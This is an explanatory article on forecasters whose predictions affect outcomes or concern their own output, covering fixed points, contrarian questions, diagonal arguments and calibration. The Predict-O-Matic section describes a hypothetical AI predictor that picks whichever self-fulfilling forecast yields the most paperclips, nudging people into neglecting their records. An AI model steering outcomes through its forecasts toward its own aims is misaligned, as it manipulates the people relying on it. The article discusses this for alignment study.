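# Forecasters that forecast themselves and the limits of knowing one's own future output

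## What it means for a forecaster to forecast itself

A forecaster is anything that produces predictions or probabilities, such as a person, a betting market or a computer program. Usually the forecaster is separate from what it forecasts, but sometimes the forecast changes the outcome, or the thing to be predicted is the forecaster's own next output. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) gives the example of a prominent stock analyst who thinks that shares in Acme Corp are overpriced and will still be overpriced in a month. The analyst plans a column saying so, but first considers how readers will react. Investors who read the column may sell. If they do, the price will fall, and in a month Acme will probably no longer be overpriced. So the analyst drops the column and looks for one whose claims will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell writes this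 condition as w(c) = c, where c is the column and w(c) is what happens once c is published.

Maxwell stresses that the check is extra work. An analyst who skipped it and formed a view about Acme only from the data at hand would have published the first column and been wrong.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

The analyst has to forecast an event that the forecast affects. This is a common problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) mentions traffic forecasts that send drivers onto other roads and grim economic outlooks that change what investors do. The event happens in the outside world, and the only unusual thing about it is that the forecast is one of its causes. Forecasts of this kind are reflexive; the paper calls them performative.

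Forecasting one's own later forecast is a different task. Suppose a meteorologist guesses on Monday what chance of rain she will give on Thursday for the coming Saturday. Her Thursday forecast will depend on pressure readings that nobody has taken yet, and her guess has no effect on those readings. On Thursday she can check how close her guess was. Most of what she lacks on Monday is ordinary evidence, plus anything she would work out with three more days of thinking.

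The strangest task for a forecaster is to forecast the output it is currently computing. It will get no new evidence between making the guess and producing the output, and the guess may itself be part of the calculation that produces the output. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) studies an idealised program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats this task separately from forecasting future beliefs, with one set of theorems for the program's beliefs about its present beliefs and another for its beliefs about its future ones.

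The analyst can work out how the market would respond to a column without first predicting which column will appear. She takes a candidate column, supposes it is published, works out what investors would do, and compares the result with what the column claims. A forecaster can therefore allow for its own influence without forecasting itself. Conversely, if a program writes its forecast to a file that nobody ever opens, the forecast affects nothing, but it could still be hard for the program to predict which number it will write.

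### Response functions and fixed points

A single function, the response function f, describes the analyst's hypotheticals. If the forecaster announces probability p for an event, f(p) is the event's true probability once the announcement is out. If the forecast has no influence on the event, f is constant and the problem is ordinary forecasting. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same function, but its f(p) is the probability an expert assigns to the event after announcing p. The two functions agree when the expert is right about the effect of the announcement.

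A fixed point is a forecast p for which f(p) = p. It is accurate after its own effect is counted.

Suppose a local radio station forecasts whether the town's petrol stations will run dry this week, and more alarming forecasts lead more listeners to fill their tanks. If the station announces a probability p, the true chance becomes f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Announcing 0.2 makes the true chance 0.4, so the forecast is 20 percentage points too low, even if the station judged the petrol supply perfectly. Announcing 0.9 makes the true chance 0.75, so the forecast is too high. Announcing 0.3, the part of the risk that doesn't depend on p, makes the true chance 0.45, so that forecast is also too low. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6, the only accurate forecast.

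A self-fulfilling prophecy can still be inaccurate. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely when somebody makes it, and a self-refuting one as the opposite. These definitions concern only the direction of the effect. In the petrol case, announcing 0.2 makes a shortage more likely than announcing zero does, but the forecast is still wrong by a factor of two. To be accurate, the forecast must equal the chance of a shortage once it has been announced.

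A station that knew nothing about f could still arrive at 0.6 by correcting itself. Suppose it announces 0.2 in the first week, finds that the true frequency over many similar towns was 0.4, announces 0.4 the next time, and continues this way. Its announcements run 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575, and each step halves the remaining distance to 0.6 because the slope of f is one half. Maxwell describes a similar process in a follow-up post of November 2019, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. The operators of a prediction machine repeatedly ask it the same question. Each time, the machine has data on its previous answer and on how people are likely to respond to it, so its answer keeps changing until it settles at a fixed point, even though nobody was looking for one. The machine doesn't need any notion of itself for this to happen. Two machines with no self-knowledge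 could take the same steps together if each received the other's predictions.

Some response functions have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The added term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are accurate forecasts. The newspaper could truthfully announce either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run on the same bank on the same day. Accuracy alone does not favour either forecast, though depositors would surely prefer the lower one. Announcing 0.5 leads to a true chance of about 0.48, and announcing 0.7 leads to about 0.72, so a newspaper that kept correcting its forecast would settle at 0.1 if it started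 below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it started above.

### The contrarian question

Other response functions have no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a forecaster announces the probability that there will be many infections. If the announced probability is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and infections stay few. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many infections. The true probability is therefore always 0 or 1, so only an announcement of 0 or 1 could be accurate. Neither is, because announcing 0 leads to many infections and announcing 1 keeps them few.

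This is a real-world version of what may be called a contrarian question, one whose answer is yes exactly when the forecaster gives yes a probability below some threshold c. (The Covid case differs only in what happens at exactly 0.5.) Its response function is a step, with f(p) = 1 when p is below c and f(p) = 0 otherwise. No deterministic forecast, meaning a single number chosen without randomness, is accurate, and the size of the unavoidable error depends on c. If c is 0.5, every such forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. If c is 0.8, a forecast just under 0.8 makes yes certain and is off by only a little over 20 points.

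Boeken and colleagues resolve the Covid case by changing the question. The forecaster can announce that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements stay true whatever the government decides after hearing them, because the forecast affects infections only through the choice about distancing, and the forecaster has said what follows from each choice.

That remedy works only if something in the outside world stands between the forecast and the event, and in the purest contrarian questions nothing does. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks what probability you assign to this claim: at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Growing confident that the claim is true makes it false, and growing confident that it is false makes it true. *Logical Induction*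 (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes the same thing as a share that pays a dollar if its own price on a given day is under 80 cents, and nothing otherwise. In both cases the event is the forecast itself. The evening before, you have the meteorologist's task of forecasting your own later forecast. At exactly 10 a.m., you have to forecast the output you are producing.

### The Predict-O-Matic exchange

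Much of the current argument goes back to an exchange in October 2019 on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Abram Demski published a story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about an AI system that answers questions about the world. He had in mind a system trained roughly by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a program's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. People hear the machine's predictions and act on them, so the analyst's problem arises. An engineer in the story suspects that the machine might in effect solve this problem without a built-in check. The machine keeps probabilities of events, he reasons, and its answer to a question isn't really separate from the observation it predicts. The probability of the observation given the prediction would then become the probability of an event given that same event, which must be one.

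Maxwell replied in a post two days after the story appeared. He thought that a machine like this would by default be what he called a dualist. Its model of the world might well include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, which seems to make accurate predictions, but it would treat that object like any other. He also thought the engineer's reasoning assumes that the machine has access to its prediction while it is still computing it. "It would require time travel," he wrote. A predictive model computes a prediction from data, and on the first run the prediction cannot be among the data.

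A machine might try to work out its own prediction because that prediction matters to the question. Maxwell wrote that it has then stepped into "a hall of mirrors". To predict its output, the machine simulates itself, the simulated machine simulates itself, and so on without end. Something has to stop this. A monitoring process might detect the wasted computation and substitute a coarser model, or the machine might have too little data about itself to build a detailed model in the first place. It would then be left with the kind of summary of its track record that an outsider could make.

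Maxwell's point about the order of events means that a forecaster's finished output can't be among its inputs, but an estimate of that output can. Maxwell himself offered no guarantees for a machine that uses data about its prediction process while it predicts. Demski replied in the comments under Maxwell's post that the machine may have become good, though imperfect, at predicting its own output. For example, a program that has answered the same sort of question five hundred times, always with a figure between 5% and 15%, can estimate its next figure without simulating itself.

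Another commenter, Bunthut, won the prize in Maxwell's title with a further example. Suppose the machine has a crude model of itself as "the metal box on the desk", which always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks the machine how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer depends on how much effort they put into protecting the records, which depends on the machine's prediction. Insecure records lead to more paper and more paperclips, so the crude model predicts that the box will give the lowest probability that makes itself true. The machine gives that probability, which is correct because it is self-fulfilling. The crude model lets the machine avoid an endless regress of predicting its own predictions, and using the model makes it accurate.

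The five-hundred-question program and Bunthut's box differ in whether a guess about the output affects the output. The program has first-order predictability: it can guess its own output fairly well, but whatever produces the output makes no use of the guess. With second-order predictability, a term from Demski's comment, the output already takes account of the guess, and so it anticipates its own shifts. The radio station, for example, has so far announced 0.2 and then 0.4. It can predict that its next announcement will be about 0.5, and that guess is right as long as it isn't used in the calculation. If it is used, the guess becomes wrong, because the true chance when the station says 0.5 is 0.55, so the station should say 0.55 instead. A guess of 0.55 leads in the same way to 0.575. Each new guess changes the correct output by less than the one before, and the guesses converge on 0.6.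 On a contrarian question they would not converge: a guess of 0.3 calls for an output of 1, a guess of 1 calls for 0, and a guess of 0 calls for 1 again. Demski expected that a machine with second-order predictability would have to lose some of its detailed knowledge of its output, because the output would be changing too fast to learn about.

Views differ on how much a forecaster can know about its own future output. One is that exact self-prediction is impossible because, for any predictor, a diagonal argument constructs a case that does the opposite of its prediction. Another is that a self-consistent forecast can always be found, at least if the forecaster can randomise where a discontinuity would otherwise rule one out. A third is that a forecaster can learn its own output from experience, but only to limited precision. Some also hold that a person deciding what to do should not forecast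 the choice at all. The disagreements concern what happens when the output changes quickly or already reflects a prediction of itself, whether training makes a forecaster account for its own influence (Maxwell's commenters were already debating this in 2019), and what experiments on language models show.

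## Why exact self-prediction is said to be impossible

People give three arguments that no forecaster can predict itself exactly. Writers often switch between them, but their consequences differ. In the first, a device takes in the forecast and does the opposite, so any forecast it is given is wrong. According to the second, a forecaster simulating itself would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and would never finish. This shows only that one way of forecasting fails. The third is that an output isn't available until something has computed it, so a forecast of it can't come early without a shortcut. The lack of a shortcut only makes some forecasts late.

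### A box that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. When someone feeds the box a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. The predictor has to name a colour rather than give a probability.

Let p = 1 stand for the prediction "green" and p = 0 for "red". The wiring makes the box flash colour 1 − p. A correct prediction would need p = 1 − p, but neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that equation, so the predictor must fail.

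This is a diagonal argument in its simplest form. It doesn't depend on the predictor's intelligence, so a cleverer predictor would do no better, though one allowed to randomise has a way out. The box works like a contrarian question that allows only the answers yes and no, with a physical mechanism linking the forecast to the event. The mechanism is ordinary, and Ismael points out that anyone can write a deterministic program that outputs 0 when told it will output 1, and 1 when told it will output 0.

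Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. If the world is deterministic, the past already fixes which light will flash, so the intellect should seemingly be able to predict the colour. Yet as soon as it announces its prediction, the box will flash a different colour. Michael Scriven raised the problem in 1965 as a supposed proof that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

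In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) resolve the paradox by separating two kinds of predictor. An external predictor stands outside the universe and computes what happens inside it. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, so its prediction is a physical event with effects of its own. Suppose an embedded predictor must predict a voter's choice by writing 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time, and the voter will see the slip and choose the other number. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer, it will write 0 and the voter will choose 1. An external predictor can work out both facts.

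Rummens and Cuypers note that the embedded predictor may also know perfectly well what is going to happen, but the knowledge doesn't help, because if it wrote 1 the voter would choose 0. The predictor in this example knows both its own output and the voter's choice in advance, but it can't write a correct prediction on the slip of paper. The paradox is therefore weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it first appears.

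They explain the difference between embedded and external predictions by counting equations. The laws of nature and the starting conditions fix both the embedded prediction P and the later action A. Requiring P to equal A adds a third condition on two quantities that are already fixed. The condition may hold, but nothing guarantees it. An external prediction is a third quantity, so it can take whatever value A has. When the action depends on the prediction, so that A = f(P), success requires P = f(P), the same fixed-point condition that the radio station's petrol forecast had to meet.

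Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic in thinking that such equations will generally have no solution, and in treating a person who always does what the prediction says as an exceptional case. With two possible answers, there are only four response functions (always 0, always 1, do as predicted, and do the opposite), and only the last has no fixed point. With many answers, about 63% of all possible functions have at least one fixed point. The contrary voter is the special case here, although the response functions of real systems aren't random.

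Keeping a prediction secret helps only if the predicted system can't work it out for itself. In Scriven's original version, nobody reveals the prediction, but the predicted system has the same information and powers as the predictor, so it computes the same prediction and acts against it. Several early replies treated this as a race between two calculators. Rummens and Cuypers avoid the race by requiring the prediction at a fixed time before the action. Without that requirement, a predictor could win by waiting until the other system had no time to react, which would hardly count as prediction.

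Ismael gives another reason why nothing inside a universe could be Laplace's intellect. To derive a future event from the laws, a predictor would need the total state of the world at some moment. No part of the world can collect that, because influences that will matter tomorrow may be so far away that no signal from them could have arrived today. But the contrary voter's success doesn't depend on the predictor's ignorance. Rummens and Cuypers give their predictor all the information and computing power it could need, and it still can't write the right number on the slip.

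Most predictions avoid this difficulty because they have almost no effect on what they predict. An astronomer who calculates Jupiter's position exerts a minute pull on the planet, but she can safely ignore it. Ismael makes the same point about tides in New Zealand, and contrasts them with elections and stock markets, where people change their behaviour in response to predictions.

### Wolpert's inference devices

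The physicist David Wolpert has turned the diagonal argument into a theorem that covers observation and memory as well as prediction. In Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, an inference device consists of two functions of the complete history of the universe. The setup function X gives the question the device is considering and the state of its apparatus. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity can take, there is a setup with which the device correctly answers "is this the value?" in every possible history that contains that setup.

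When the quantity is the device's own answer, the device has to handle two questions, one for each value the answer can take. Both yes and no are correct replies to "Is your answer yes?", but "Is your answer no?" has no correct reply. If the device answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. In symbols, a correct reply would require Y = −Y. Every device therefore has at least one quantity that it can't infer.

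The proof assumes nothing about physics or computing power, so it holds in a finite universe without chaos and for devices that could solve problems no computer can. It holds even if the device answers after the event, or if somebody has already loaded the correct value into the computer it consults. The theorem is therefore about whether an answer can be guaranteed correct when the question is about that same answer, rather than about foresight as such.

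A second device built to infer what the first one can't may succeed, but the two together form a larger device, and there will be something else that it can't infer. Wolpert also shows that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will fail to answer yes. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. Among any number of such independent devices, at most one can infer all the others. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert had already compared his results to the halting theorem, Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop.

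Wolpert's theorem rules out only a guarantee that a device is right about itself. It allows a device that is right about itself in 99 histories out of 100. It also allows a device that correctly answers questions about some other output, such as a number it will print an hour later, as long as giving the answer doesn't make it false.

### Simulating oneself

Maxwell's hall of mirrors, in which a machine simulates itself simulating itself, arises even if no one tries to defy the prediction. People sometimes attribute the problem to space. A program that contained a full copy of itself would also have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on, so it seems it would be infinitely long.

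That version is mistaken. Stephen Kleene proved in his 1938 recursion theorem that for any computable procedure that takes a program's code as input, some program carries out the procedure on its own code. Such a program can be built from instructions followed by a quoted copy of those instructions. It writes out the quoted text twice, first without quotation marks and then with them, which produces the complete program. The quoted copy never has to contain a further copy of itself. The program can then analyse, measure or run its own code.

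A program that tries to predict its own output by simulating itself falls into a regress. Suppose it obtains its own code, simulates it step by step until the simulation gives an output, and then prints the same output. Each simulated step takes at least one real step. If the program finished after T steps, it would have spent at least T steps on the simulation, plus a few more on obtaining the code and printing the answer. The total would be more than T, which is a contradiction, so the program never finishes. The simulated program never finishes either, because it also has to simulate itself.

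A finite machine must also store its own later states, a problem that Kleene's theorem does not address. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, considers a computer that predicts its complete memory at twice the speed of real time. After t seconds it holds a picture of its memory at 2t, which contains a picture of its memory at 4t, which contains one of its memory at 8t, and so on. After one second the computer would therefore hold its entire future. Syrakos concludes that this is impossible for a finite memory, unless the computer is idle or the "prediction" only keeps pace with the present. He adds that if all N bits of the later memory matter, the computer needs N bits now to represent them and has none left for any other task.

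Syrakos's conclusion seems slightly too strong. For example, suppose a digital counter starts at zero and adds one each second. Its reading at time t is t, so doubling it gives the reading at 2t, and doubling again gives the reading at 4t. The counter contains its whole future in this sense without holding anything infinite, because one simple rule generates every reading. Syrakos's argument applies to machines whose later states have no such summary, presumably including a computer that is simulating itself in full detail.

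The regress therefore rules out one method of self-prediction, in which the predictor simulates every step of its own working faster than it actually works. A program can predict its output in other ways. If its last line prints 7 whatever the earlier lines find, and the earlier lines are sure to finish, the program can read that line in its own code and determine its output without simulating anything. A forecaster can also predict its own output approximately from a coarse model of itself or from its past record.

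### The time a prediction takes

Reading the code may be enough to predict a program that always prints 7, but the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that no similar method works for every program. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), he defines a decider as anything that takes in a question, processes it and answers yes or no. He then asks whether one method can predict what every decider will answer.

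If deciders may take as long as they like, no such method exists, however slow. The halting theorem already shows that no program can determine, for every decider and question, whether the decider will ever answer. This limit matters little for a forecast with a publication date. Syrakos remarks that anyone can compute the state of a program after a trillion steps by running it that long, and that the halting problem arises only when the question is whether the program will *ever* do something.

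Lloyd therefore sets a deadline and treats a decider that has not answered by then as having decided no. *Free agency and determinism* (2021), which sets out his argument, notes that a program can predict all such decisions by running the decider until the deadline. But Lloyd shows that no program can predict the decisions of all deciders within the deciders' own time limit.

Lloyd's proof adapts a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It uses a table with a row for each decider and a column for each question, both numbered the same way. The entry f(d, k) is decider d's answer to question k within the time limit T, which grows with the length of the numbers involved. If some program could compute any entry within that limit, another program, g, could look up the diagonal entry for any k and return the opposite, so that g(k) = not f(k, k), also within the limit.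 That would make g one of the deciders, with its own row. But the entry in the column with g's own number would have to be g's answer, which is defined as the opposite of that same entry. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute every entry within the limit. Lloyd notes that time of the order of T² is enough to compute g, so if T is 1,000 steps, roughly a million steps are enough.

Diagonal arguments get their name from the table, and g contradicts entries in the table just as Ismael's box contradicts a spoken prediction. Here, though, the predictor can be right if it takes longer.

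Lloyd claims that deciders can't *in general* predict their decisions. The proof shows that any single method covering all deciders and all questions will, in at least one case, take longer than the decider does. It doesn't show that every decider, or every decision, is hard to predict. For example, suppose a program checks whether the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 is even by adding them one at a time. Anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can calculate that the sum is 500,500 and predict the answer "yes" long before the program finishes. The program could even predict itself by using the formula to announce the result before doing the addition.

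Lloyd accepts much of this. He says that some decisions are predictable, although without a deadline there is no way to tell in advance exactly which ones. He also allows for predictors that make mistakes. Any given algorithm must then fail some of the time, but better algorithms can fail less and less often.

Lloyd nevertheless claims more in his summary than he proves. He writes that a decider can't know her decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process, which would take at least as much effort as deciding. But he also supplies a counterexample. For years he went to lunch with his wife at a restaurant in Santa Fe, studied the menu for a long time, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. She knew all along what he was going to order, presumably without reproducing his deliberations, because she had seen him order it before. He had the same evidence about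 his own choice.

Ismael objects to Lloyd's argument on other grounds. She thinks computing time is beside the point, because a person who could predict her own decision very quickly could still look at the prediction and do something else. This is true of someone who sees the prediction in time and wants to defy it. But Lloyd's theorem also applies when the person never sees the prediction and has no wish to defy it, and Ismael's objection doesn't cover that case. Neither argument therefore makes the other unnecessary.

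### Is self-prediction "objectively impossible"?

The philosopher Izolda Takács makes the strongest claim of this kind. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, she argues that it is objectively impossible for a physical agent to predict itself, even with complete information and unlimited computing power. She says Rummens and Cuypers overlook this case, in which the predictor and the system it predicts are the same. She concedes that they are right about separate systems. For example, if she predicts that Jacob will vote for the Democrats and posts the prediction to him, but he opens the letter after voting, she may well have been correct.

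Her main argument adapts one by Donald MacKay, who took part in the debate of the 1960s. In it, Peter's brain works like clockwork, and he has a computer that can calculate what he will decide. From the laws L and the facts S about his brain, the computer correctly derives a decision P and displays it. Reading P changes Peter's brain, so the facts are now S′, which includes his knowledge of P. L and S′ imply a new decision, P′. If the computer displays P′, his brain changes again, and the same problem arises for every later prediction it displays.

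But P′ may be the same as P. If the screen says that Peter will have tea at four, as he does every day, reading it certainly alters his brain, but he will probably still have tea at four. Takács writes that the earlier prediction "can immediately become obsolete", but her argument requires that it must. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, someone predicts that I will help my neighbour mend his shed, and I see no good reason not to. When the response isn't contrary, the revised predictions can converge, as the radio station's guesses did on 0.6. Wolpert dismisses as simply false the idea that a prediction can't allow for the effect of someone learning it, and points to adaptive control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with systems that adjust to their own effects.

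Takács also relies on Victor Gijsbers, who argues that the paradox has the same structure as the halting theorem and so doesn't require anyone to reveal the prediction. She takes this to prove that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. But in the passage she quotes, Gijsbers claims only that a predictor will not "in general" be able to predict a given system. Like Lloyd's theorem, this implies that prediction will fail in some cases, but not that Peter's tea is unpredictable.

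Syrakos replies to the paradox, not to Takács. His example is a row of falling dominoes with a heavy block near the end, which can be placed either to prop up the last domino or to let it fall. A predictor who knows all this must announce the result by moving the block. Under the rules, the propping position means "it will fall" and the other position means "it will stand", so her announcement is false whichever she chooses. Described without the word "predict", her task is to prop up the domino and have it fall, or to leave it unsupported and have it stand. No one would expect that to be possible, or think its impossibility showed anything about determinism. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict an event while acting to make the prediction false.

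This seems right about determinism, but it is less help to a forecaster who can publish a forecast only by moving the block. She may understand the dominoes completely and still have no true forecast to announce. Syrakos agrees with Takács that machines can't predict themselves exactly, but for the reasons about memory and speed, which don't involve defiance.

The three arguments rule out a predictor that gives exact, definite answers about every system, including itself, when those answers may reach the systems they describe. Each of these conditions matters. Ismael mentions that a predictor can't wrongly answer the question "What is the answer that is about to appear on your screen?", because whatever appears is correct. A program that always prints 7 can predict itself exactly because it doesn't have to predict every other program too. The program with five hundred similar answers behind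 it can still make a rough guess at its next one. The three arguments give no reason to expect that guess to be far wrong, as long as the calculation doesn't use it.

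## Why a self-consistent forecast can always be found

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that people act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and that their actions change the outcome it was about. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls the same year, accepted that forecasts change outcomes. But they argued that a forecaster can in principle allow for the change and publish a forecast that comes true.

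The argument assumes only that the response function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. A fixed point must then exist. The general proof uses L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that a continuous function from a solid ball or cube into itself maps at least one point to itself. For a single probability, a simpler theorem from calculus is enough.

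### Crossing the diagonal

Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the event's true probability f(p), and that f is continuous. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the forecast is too low. At p = 0, g equals f(0), which can't be negative. At p = 1, g equals f(1) − 1, which can't be positive. A continuous function can't get from one side of zero to the other without passing through zero, so g(p) = 0 for some p, which means f(p) = p.

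Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show this with a drawing they credit to Simon. It is a square with a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. One point, anywhere on the left edge, marks the outcome after a forecast of 0, and another, anywhere on the right edge, marks the outcome after a forecast of 1. Any unbroken line that joins the two points inside the square must touch the diagonal.

Simon was interested in voters who react to published polls. Some join the candidate who seems to be winning (a bandwagon effect), and others rally to the one who seems to be losing (an underdog effect). Suppose candidate A would get 52% of the vote without a published forecast, but underdog voting lowers her share by 1.5 points for every point by which a forecast puts her above 50%. For forecasts P between 40% and 60%, her share is f(P) = 0.52 − 1.5(P − 0.5). If a pollster publishes 52%, her share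 will drop to 49% and she will lose. But if the pollster publishes 50.8%, her share will drop by 1.2 points to exactly 50.8%, matching the forecast.

The 52% figure is what Grunberg and Modigliani called a private prediction, meaning one that doesn't influence events, and 50.8% is the correct public prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reports their conclusion that the main difficulties of forecasting society already arise in private prediction. On this view, publishing a forecast gives the forecaster another equation to solve but doesn't make a correct forecast impossible in principle.

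Simon's proof had critics. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) is subtitled "a refutation". The physicist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A vote share can change only by whole votes, so it moves in jumps.

Barrow is right that an exact fixed point may not exist. If the electorate is a single contrary voter, the pollster can't be right. But if there are a million voters, and each changes sides at a slightly different forecast, the response curve moves in steps of one millionth. At worst it crosses the diagonal partway down a step, so some forecast will be wrong by no more than one vote. The objection becomes serious when many people switch at the same figure. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions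 school counsellors who often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to a student.

A LessWrong discussion, *fixed points and free will*, raises a related problem about computers. A program has to represent a number as a string of digits, and some numbers can be written as two different strings, as one half can be written as 0.5000… or 0.4999…. Suppose somebody makes an event 25% likely if the first digit after the decimal point is 5 or more, and 75% likely otherwise. This rule is continuous on strings, because strings with the same first digit get the same response, but it has no fixed point. It isn't continuous on probabilities, because the response jumps at one half. Brouwer's theorem therefore covers people who respond to the probability itself, but not a machine that responds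 to the digits used to write it.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit by studying Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. If the public prediction draws on more than a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

### From existence to a method

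The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but to calculate that it is 50.8%, the pollster has to know how voters will respond. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters need to know every equation of the model, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never learn all this. If voters took the election forecast only half as seriously, so that each point it put A above 50% lowered A's share by three quarters of a point, the correct public forecast would be about 51.1%.

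Trial and error won't necessarily find it either. The radio station in the petrol example reached its fixed point by repeatedly announcing the last true frequency, because the slope of its response function was one half. The pollster's slope is −1.5. If she publishes 52%, the result is 49%. If she publishes 49% in the next identical election, the result is 53.5%, and publishing 53.5% gives 46.75%. Each error is 1.5 times the previous one, so her forecasts move further from 50.8% each time.

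Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition under which a predictive model stabilizes when its operators keep retraining it on the data produced under its last version. For suitably smooth losses (measures of error), retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how much the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the model is a single forecast and the loss is squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1, which is true for the radio station but not for the pollster.

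A better procedure follows from the proof. There is a fixed point above any forecast that turns out too low and below any that turns out too high, so the pollster can keep halving the interval that must contain one. This works for any slope, and ten trials narrow the full range from 0 to 1 to about a thousandth. Real pollsters can't do this, because it requires ten elections in which voters respond in the same way.

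In practice people also learn from earlier forecasts. Palacio-Vera describes how the economist Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of agricultural markets in 1964. In this model, the price settles into equilibrium through shrinking oscillations if the public forecast is exactly right and the market meets certain stability conditions, but it never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is even slightly wrong.

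In Palacio-Vera's own model, members of a large crowd revise their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors joining a bank run. If a significant share of the crowd are hermits, a forecaster who can predict correctly in private can also do so in public, without knowing how much people believe forecasts. This is more favourable to the forecaster than Grunberg and Modigliani's result. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't.

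When a forecaster of trackers succeeds, there may have been nothing definite to predict before the announcement, because the announcement settles what people will do. Similarly, the newspaper could have accurately announced either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but gives no reason to choose one over another.

### Calibration and the contrarian question

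A contrarian question has a discontinuous response curve. The curve drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold c, and the diagonal passes through the gap, so no single forecast can be accurate. A forecaster who faces such questions repeatedly may still meet a weaker standard called calibration.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability v she announces, the event happens on a fraction v of the occasions when she announces it. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Perdomo treats calibration as the indispensable test of a probabilistic forecast, but it is not a demanding one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every day is calibrated without knowing which days will be rainy.

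Even so, no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on a contrarian question that comes up every day with c = 0.5. For any number she announces, the event either always follows or never does, so its frequency differs from the forecast by at least 50 percentage points. Switching between numbers doesn't help, because this is true of each one. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help either if an opponent can compute it, as in Scriven's puzzle.

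Randomising solves this by filling the gap in the curve. Suppose the forecaster sometimes announces 0.499 and sometimes 0.5. The event happens after 0.499 and doesn't happen after 0.5, so by changing the mixture she can give it any frequency from 0 to 1. These mixtures form a vertical line across the gap, and the line crosses the diagonal. If she announces the two numbers equally often, her average forecast is 0.4995 and the event happens half the time.

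This works better if her opponent must commit to an outcome before she draws her number, because he then can't contradict the particular number that comes up. Perdomo credits Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 work with pioneering the study of calibration for sequences of forecasts. But people who read a published forecast respond after they see the number. Someone who sorts the record by exact forecast will find that the event always followed 0.499 and never followed 0.5. The forecaster looks calibrated only to someone who treats those two forecasts as practically the same.

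Perdomo works on this harder case, letting outcomes respond to the published number in any way. He requires the forecast errors to average nearly zero under each test on a list. A test gives each occasion a weight that depends on the forecast and on what is known about that occasion. The simplest test weights all occasions equally, so it compares the average forecast with the average outcome. Perdomo identifies this as the guarantee that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani considered.

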